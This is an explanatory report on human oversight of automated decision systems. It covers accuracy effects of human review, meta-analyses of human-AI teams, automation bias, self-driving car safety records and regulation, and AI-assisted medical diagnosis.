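Requiring an official's approval can stop a mistake before it hurts anyone, but every applicant has to wait. If the official watches the system instead, applicants don't have to wait, but the official has to notice a problem and act in time. Review afterwards comes too late to help applicants already affected, though it can expose patterns that aren't visible in a single decision, such as a higher refusal rate for one ethnic group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the phrase "over the loop" for people who set a system's objectives and review its overall results.

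Appeals correct only some mistakes. Green (2021) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that appeals rely on people to seek help after a decision has harmed them, and many lack the knowledge or means to do so. Appeals also miss mistakes in the applicant's favour, since someone who wrongly receives a benefit has no reason to complain.

An organisation can combine several forms of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital where a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, developers watch for a gradual loss of accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order retraining. Brooks's rule about people in the loop doesn't cover which of these forms a hospital needs most.

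### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer. The person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be able to decide freely and stay attentive, and want to reduce the risk. An overseer with a broken stop button fails the first condition. Knight Capital's staff came close to failing the first two because their monitoring tool was inadequate.

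In an office, these conditions mean that overseers need information, time, skill, authority and a reason to disagree. An official who has 30 seconds per application and sees only the program's recommendation can do little except approve it. Formal authority is not enough if managers judge staff by how many cases they finish, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises that overruling the machine should not harm an employee's career. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) warns that without such conditions, overseers may rubber-stamp decisions and take responsibility for results they couldn't influence.

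Overseers have a reason to disagree with a machine if they have information it lacks. An official who reads the same form as the program usually has no such information, but one who has interviewed the applicant may well have some. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model had beaten both the model and unaided people. It found that the people using the model probably did well partly because they knew facts the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models learn more.

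Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. This test is stricter than checking whether the overseer has a training certificate and a stop button, and it requires measuring the results.

### When overruling the machine helps

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, so its accuracy is 95%. A reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors but also overrules 40 of the 950 right answers. That leaves 950 + 30 − 40 = 940 right answers, so accuracy falls to 94%.

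In general, let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly overrules. Then

change in accuracy = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *w*

and review raises accuracy only if

*c* / *w* > (1 − *e*) / *e*

With a 5% error rate, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. This reviewer corrects 60% of wrong answers and spoils about 4.2% of right ones, a ratio of only about 14.

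The condition tightens quickly as the machine improves. Here is the same reviewer working with four different machines:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review | Most right answers the reviewer could spoil without lowering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 34 | 88.6% | 15% |
| 90% | 60 | 38 | 92.2% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 30 | 40 | 94.0% | 3.2% |
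| 99% | 6 | 42 | 95.4% | 0.6% |

The reviewer greatly improves the weakest machine's results and makes the best machine's results much worse. In practice, the reviewer would probably also correct a smaller share of a better machine's errors, because those errors tend to be harder to spot. They are also rarer, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a well-documented "prevalence effect", in which people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears.

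### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to approval before action.

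To compare tests with different scoring systems, the researchers used a measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison group) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for overestimates in small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means people with AI scored about 5 points higher.

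People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

In October 2026 the same researchers published a new meta-analysis that updates itself as studies appear (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, whereas the earlier experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35).

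AI agents did most of the study selection. They started with 1,759 records and followed citations until they had 15,495. They kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts and 420 after reading the full papers. Each paper had to be in English, be peer-reviewed, and report an experiment that measured people both alone and with generative AI. A model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the original decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong figures in the data it checked.

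The second result rests on much less data than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 experiments, also included results for AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20, but it remained statistically significant. The benchmark is also hard to beat, since an organisation may not know beforehand whether its staff or its machine would do better alone.

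Relative skill made the largest difference in the 2024 analysis. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
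|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Per 1,000 cases, people who could overrule the AI gave 40 fewer correct answers than the AI alone when judging hotel reviews, but 170 more when identifying birds. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from how well people judged when to overrule it.

When choosing between fixed options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). They did slightly better when creating something such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a job. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues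 treat these newer patterns as ideas to test in further experiments, because features such as task and type of participant overlap across studies.

Neither meta-analysis shows how oversight works over months in a real workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments in this field use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI in their ordinary work.

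Average accuracy can also hide the main benefit of oversight. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs £1,000, whether the machine or the reviewer makes it. The reviewer who corrected 30 errors and spoiled 40 right answers then causes a net loss of £10,000. But if the same 1,000 cases contain one more machine error that would cost £1 million, review is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 100 chance of stopping that error. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes. An experiment with a few hundred cases may not include any such mistakes, in which case it can't show whether people would catch them.

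### Why people are poor at watching machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained much of the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about factories, power stations and aircraft. She observed that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest. The operator's main jobs are then to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.

Automation makes both jobs harder. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may be clumsy at the controls. But a takeover usually means something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before a shift to find this out. Someone who has to take over within seconds, as a driver may in a partly automated car, doesn't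 have time to do that.

Watching is hard even for people who want to do it well. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that nobody can keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

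Bainbridge's most serious irony is that operators have little basis for checking the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. She called such checking "an impossible task". That is too strong when a person can easily see the machine's mistakes, such as when an AI confuses two birds, but it applies to much of the work that people now give to AI.

Automation bias makes matters worse. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, covers errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's bad advice. An official at the benefits agency might overlook a forged document that the program had passed, or refuse an eligible family because the program recommended refusal.

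*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. It concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. In an experiment described in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, but incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.

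The size of the bias varies, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on easy identification tasks where an AI gave wrong advice. The estimated chance of following that advice was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets differ from the public in many ways, so the result doesn't show that military training made the difference.

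The same problem takes a new form with AI agents, which deliver finished work that looks right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained silent defects. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it.

### Who gets the blame

When oversight fails, people tend to blame whoever was nearest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The difference is that a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, at the expense of an operator who had limited control over the technology.

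One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a relief valve there opened as designed and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they judged it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted.

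The operators did make things worse, so the accident is also a warning that a person who overrules a machine can cause the disaster that oversight is meant to prevent. But early news reports focused on human error and gave less attention to the misleading instruments. Managers had also cut corners on valve tests and ignored persistent trouble with clogged filters.

Elish's other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving control to pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude. Bainbridge had described a similar situation 26 years earlier.

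Overseers may not accept the blame others place on them. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. An organisation that puts someone without a meaningful choice in charge may have nobody who feels responsible.

### Green's case against oversight rules

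Ben Green argues that many governments have adopted oversight rules without evidence that they work. He examined 41 policies from around the world on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful".

Green finds problems with all three approaches. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official rubber-stamp them. Giving officials discretion often makes decisions worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Policies that require meaningful oversight usually call for officials to understand the algorithm, but in some studies explanations made people trust it more even when it was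 wrong.

Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make bad systems acceptable and shift the blame onto the staff who use them. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies that supplied the system chose to put it into use, so they are more responsible than the detectives.

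Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since human operators have caught machine errors in several studies and researchers are learning what helps them do so. Green himself cites a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. The meta-analyses confirm that adding a person often makes a strong machine worse, but the 2024 results also show people improving on machines weaker than themselves. Green is right that a law shouldn't assume oversight works, but it clearly does work in some jobs.

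Better review would not resolve his concern about blame, because leaders could still adopt a bad system and hold junior staff responsible for its failures. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. This would at least record which body made the decision. But the oversight would also need testing after launch, since overseers' attention may fade after months of watching a machine that seldom fails.

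### Designs that improve review

One promising design sends a reviewer only the cases where the machine is unsure. Suppose the machine that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases flags 100 cases as doubtful, and 35 of those are errors. To improve accuracy, the reviewer then needs to be only about twice as likely to correct an error as to spoil a right answer, instead of 19 times as likely. If the reviewer who lowered accuracy to 94% corrects and spoils answers at the same rates as before, they correct 21 errors and spoil about three right answers. Overall accuracy rises to about 96.8%, and the reviewer reads a tenth as many cases.

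Sterz and colleagues describe a version of this called conformal prediction. The machine gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. Developers determine the size of the sets by testing the machine on past cases with known answers. The machine acts on its answer if the set contains only one, and a person chooses if it contains several. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from the machine's set made more accurate decisions.

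Reviewers can also form their own opinion before they see the machine's, because a person who sees the machine's answer first may just look for reasons to agree with it. Green cites experiments in which this order improved joint decisions, and also suggests testing a rule that staff must give written reasons for overruling an algorithm.

Asking reviewers to consider both sides has had less success. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Some of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them more accurate when the model was wrong but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

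Researchers disagree about whether showing people more of a machine's workings helps. NASA slides argue that transparency can reduce the problems people have when automation fails, because it helps them follow what is happening. Green cites an experiment in which transparency made people worse at finding a model's mistakes. More information probably helps when it draws attention to a likely fault and hinders when it only adds to what people have to read.

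Bainbridge suggested that operators get practice by running the process by hand for a short time each shift, or by training on a simulator. She also thought machines should fail obviously and, where possible, shut themselves down. If a failure would be unacceptable and neither a person nor an automatic system could respond in time, she thought engineers should not build the plant.

Sending only doubtful cases to a reviewer has a similar limit, because it depends on the machine flagging the cases it is likely to get wrong. In the example, the machine gets 15 of the 900 unreviewed cases wrong. If conditions change and it makes more errors in cases it rates as certain, the reviewer won't see those either, so an auditor still needs to check a random sample of the unreviewed decisions.

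## Self-driving cars

Companies that automate driving still rely on people in three roles. A driver may supervise the car throughout the journey or take over only when the car signals. If the car has no driver, a remote worker may send it guidance. Both driver roles work badly when the driver has only seconds to act. On city streets, Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they still need human help when they stop in the wrong place or can't interpret a scene.

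### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels. The levels differ mainly in who has to watch the road and who has to respond when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it is meant for, called its operational design domain.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who responds to a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Driver | Driver | Ordinary cruise control |
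| 2 | Driver | Driver | Ford BlueCruise, Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | System | Driver, when the system asks | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4 | System, in stated conditions | System | Waymo's taxis |
| 5 | System, everywhere | System | None yet |

Level 3 cars are very rare, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). A level describes how a person and a system divide the work of driving, not how well the system drives. The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for catching its mistakes, even if it goes for weeks without making one.

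### Drivers who supervise

IIHS warns that supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous, which makes it hard to stay attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In an earlier trial, IIHS and MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. By the end, those whose car could steer within its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they were at the start.

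In the best-documented failure of a supervising driver, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing. Uber wanted the system to become driverless eventually, but it was testing the car with an employee at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

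| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It kept changing the classification, discarding her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path |
| 1.2 | It recognised the danger, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms |
| 0.2 | It began to slow the car and sounded an alert |
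| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the wheel |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph and was some 110 metres away when it first detected the pedestrian. The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and a television programme was streaming on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash.

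The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, had cut the crew from two people to one, and rarely checked whether operators were paying attention. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. She failed to pay attention, but Uber had chosen to rely on a bored person as the main protection against a system that had trouble recognising pedestrians.

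Ordinary drivers now do a similar job in Teslas. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights or entering oncoming lanes, which the drivers were supposed to prevent.

The reports show that supervision sometimes fails, but not how often. Police records don't show whether automation was on, and *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) explains that outsiders have to rely on the crash rates manufacturers choose to publish. Those rates can mislead, because people tend to use automation on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile than on city streets.

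### Drivers who take over on request

The driver of a Level 3 car can look away from the road but has to take over when the car signals. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeovers and found an average time of about 2.7 seconds. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over without any emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. After taking the controls, drivers in a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014) needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

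At 130 km/h, a car travels nearly 100 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 900 metres in 25.7 seconds. United Nations rules for Level 3 cars normally give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. That is enough for most drivers but not for the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, so the car must be able to stop safely without them.

A car that can handle an emergency for ten seconds and then stop safely already does most of what a Level 4 car does. The driver is there mainly to take over so that the car doesn't have to stop, which weakens the case for Level 3. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, gave up on handing control back to drivers after it filmed test users napping, putting on make-up and using their phones.

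### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has analysed 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. The cars had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's figures include crashes that other people caused and injuries to people outside its cars.

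The crash rate for human drivers comes from police records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts this rate by giving more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, since crashes are more common in dense districts. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it counts every 68 reported injury crashes as 100.

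*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study covering 2021 to 2024, is the main independent check. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

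The two studies reach similar overall conclusions but differ greatly on San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27, but their area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, and they do not add unreported crashes. The rate Waymo reports for its own cars, 0.67, is still about 55% lower than Teoh and colleagues' human rate for all cities, 1.49. This comparison is crude because the years and cities differ, but it suggests that the advantage is real even if 82% is too high.

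Insurance data support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids. Waymo employees co-wrote that study, so it is not independent.

All these comparisons use average human driving, which includes drunk and distracted driving, so they do not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also has an advantage unrelated to driving skill, because a car without a driver has fewer people in it to injure. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty.

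The crash descriptions give some idea of how well the cars drive. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The Waymos' own mistakes mostly came from being too cautious, such as stopping where they shouldn't.

Tesla's driverless taxis have too short a record for a useful safety comparison. The service began in Austin in 2025 with employees aboard, and by late July 2026 its cars had driven about 380,000 miles unsupervised, according to Electrek. At the human crash rate that Waymo uses as a benchmark, human drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer. Understanding AI found that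 Tesla also removes almost all the important details from its crash reports, including the description of what happened.

### How many miles would show fewer deaths

Deaths are so rare that even Waymo's record is barely long enough to judge them. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. If a fleet's true rate is *F* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*Fn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below *F*, the fleet must drive far enough without a death for that chance to fall to 5%:

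*n* = −ln(0.05) / *F* ≈ 3 / *F*

At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet only 20% safer than human drivers would have some deaths, and would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

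Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles, close to 275 million, but they have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car struck him or her. Neither death appears to be Waymo's fault, but both belong in the comparison because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault.

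The study by Teoh and colleagues allows a closer comparison. They counted 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, without freeways, in the areas where Waymo operated. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about six over Waymo's distance. The miles a fleet needs to show a lower rate with 95% confidence depend on how many fatal crashes it has along the way:

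| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |
| 5 | 477 million |

With two fatal crashes, the requirement is 286 million miles, and Waymo's total in June 2026 was just short of that. Waymo has probably passed it by now, but each further fatal crash raises the requirement. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Dallas is outside the five areas in Waymo's analysis, but if Waymo counted this crash, the requirement would rise to 352 million miles.

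The table uses exact probabilities for small counts. RAND's method for comparing two rates uses a normal approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. For a fleet whose fatal-crash rate is 80% below the human rate, RAND's formula gives 88 million miles, which is less than the 136 million needed with no fatal crashes.

The human rate of 2.2 may also be too high for a fair comparison. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower crashes are less likely to kill people. If the right rate were half as high, every distance in the table would double. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

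### What remote workers do

When a Waymo can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote worker, such as which of several paths is best. A Waymo spokesman told Michael Hiltzik, for his Los Angeles Times column *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, that the car always remains in control and nobody can drive it remotely. Waymo also pays gig workers to go to stuck cars, for example to shut a door a passenger left open.

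It is unclear how often the cars need help. Brooks wrote in 2024 that remote staff were helping San Francisco's driverless cars every couple of minutes. That rate can't apply to every Waymo today. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. If every car requested help every two minutes, each worker would have to answer about 21 requests a minute. Waymo's published safety data don't include the number of requests.

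This arrangement works only if the cars send their requests at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals across much of San Francisco. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some first sent a remote worker a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers blocked junctions.

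Suppose each of 3,000 cars normally requests help once an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds to answer. That keeps 25 workers busy on average. If a power cut makes 1,000 of the cars request help every three minutes, those cars alone need 167 workers. With 70 on duty, the queue keeps growing. A company can reduce the problem by hiring more staff or by making its cars request help less often, but an emergency that affects the whole city will still produce many requests at once.

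Faults in a company's own systems can also affect many cars at once, unlike the mistakes of human drivers, which are more common on an ordinary day. In April 2026, taxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI.

### Recalls and California's freeway ban

Waymo's safety figures do not cover freeways, where its cars have repeatedly had trouble with roadworks. In June 2026 the company recalled nearly 4,000 taxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were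 holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo replied that an incident on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It then paused driving on all US freeways, which affected five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the company's second freeway halt of the year.

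The ban is compatible with Waymo's good record on city streets. Regulators had good reason not to wait for crash statistics, because a car that enters a closure may encounter workers on foot. Roadworks are too common to count as unusual events from the long tail, but each site has its own arrangement of cones, signs and closed lanes, so correcting the software for one may not help with the next.

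Driverless car recalls often require only a software update. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. One update can correct every car in a fleet, which no driving course could do for human drivers, but until it is installed, every car has the same fault.

### What the law requires

Laws differ on whether a driverless car needs a person aboard and on who must supervise it from elsewhere:

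| Country | Person aboard | Who is responsible instead |
|---|---|---|
| United States | States decide. Arizona, California and Texas allow driverless taxis, while New York has required a person at the wheel | Depends on the state. California requires a communication link to a remote operator |
| United Kingdom | Not for approved journeys with "no user in charge" | A licensed operator |
| Germany | Not in approved areas, under a 2021 law | A "technical supervisor", who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres |
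| China | Not for fully driverless taxis with local approval. Other automated taxis need one | Remote safety staff, at least one for every three cars, under national guidelines of 2023 |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also covers cars that may ask a person to take over. That person is not liable for how the car drives itself, but becomes responsible again once the car has asked them to take over and they have had a reasonable time to respond. The Act requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for trials of driverless taxis before then.

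China's staffing rule, one worker for every three cars, is much stricter than Waymo's practice of 70 workers for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. China's ratio would have helped with San Francisco's backlog, but would require about 14 times as many workers. It might not help when a fault stops a whole fleet, as in Wuhan, if remote workers can't restart the cars. Germany's law is more specific about what the supervisor must be able to do and does not require anyone to watch each car continuously.

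### Whether to keep a driver aboard

The case for a driver is strongest when a car has stopped and someone has minutes to act. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not ready for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in a traffic lane. Two minutes and 18 seconds later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A driver could have moved the Waymo in time. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, and it then stood on his foot for more than eight minutes. In Miami, another Waymo blocked a freeway ramp for 45 minutes. A driver could also have helped in either case.

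A driver is much less useful when a car makes a sudden mistake at speed. Uber's operator had at most 5.6 seconds to react, and she was looking at her phone. Professional drivers can also cause crashes. In Atlanta in January 2026, a safety driver for May Mobility fell asleep with a hand on the wheel. The hand stopped the car from steering itself, and the car hit a fire hydrant.

A driver would probably not have prevented most of Waymo's recent serious crashes. Of the 78 crashes, Understanding AI describes about eight in which Waymo's behaviour may have contributed. Preventing all eight would have cut the total by about a tenth, although an alert driver might also have avoided a few crashes that other people caused. A driver would also add a person who could get hurt to every taxi that now travels empty. In the IIHS study, 81% of crashes involving empty Waymos damaged only property, compared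 with 55% of those with people aboard.

The evidence therefore favours running Waymo's cars without a driver on city streets. It doesn't yet favour this on freeways, or for companies with short or secret records. A new company also can't prove beforehand that its cars are safe, because it would need hundreds of millions of miles to show a lower death rate. Test drivers are a sensible precaution at that stage if the company, unlike Uber, monitors their attention and keeps the car's own emergency braking on.

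Once a fleet has a good record, regulators could set a time limit for moving a car that has stopped in a dangerous place. Companies could meet the limit with an attendant aboard, a remote driver or a nearby crew. A limit of two minutes might have prevented the pickup truck's fall, and it would not require anyone to watch the road for hours.

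## Medical diagnosis

Hospitals and researchers use AI for diagnosis in four ways, which leave different amounts of the work to a doctor:

- Second reader: the AI checks an image that a doctor also reads.
- Sorter: the AI decides which cases doctors see first, or how many doctors look at each one.
- Adviser: the AI suggests diagnoses while a doctor works on a case.
- Sole decision-maker: the AI gives a result that no doctor checks.

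The strongest evidence for AI in diagnosis comes from breast screening, where radiologists found more cancers with much less reading when AI sorted and marked the images. On written cases, the best AI systems diagnose far more accurately than general doctors, but doctors who consult AI often gain only part of that accuracy. AI can already screen for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, though few other tasks have such good evidence. Diagnostic mistakes also take longer to count than car crashes, because a missed cancer may go undetected for years.

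### How MAI-DxO works

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a program that makes a general language model investigate a case step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

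One model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr Hypothesis lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those diagnoses. Dr Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, Dr Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little, and Dr Checklist checks that the panel's requests are valid and consistent.

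A separate model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and releases only what the panel asks for. If the panel orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the rest of the case, because an answer of "not available" would hint that the panel was on the wrong track. Another model marks the final diagnosis out of five. A score of four or more counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis.

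In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, without the panel, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. With the panel, the same model considered poisons a patient could find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

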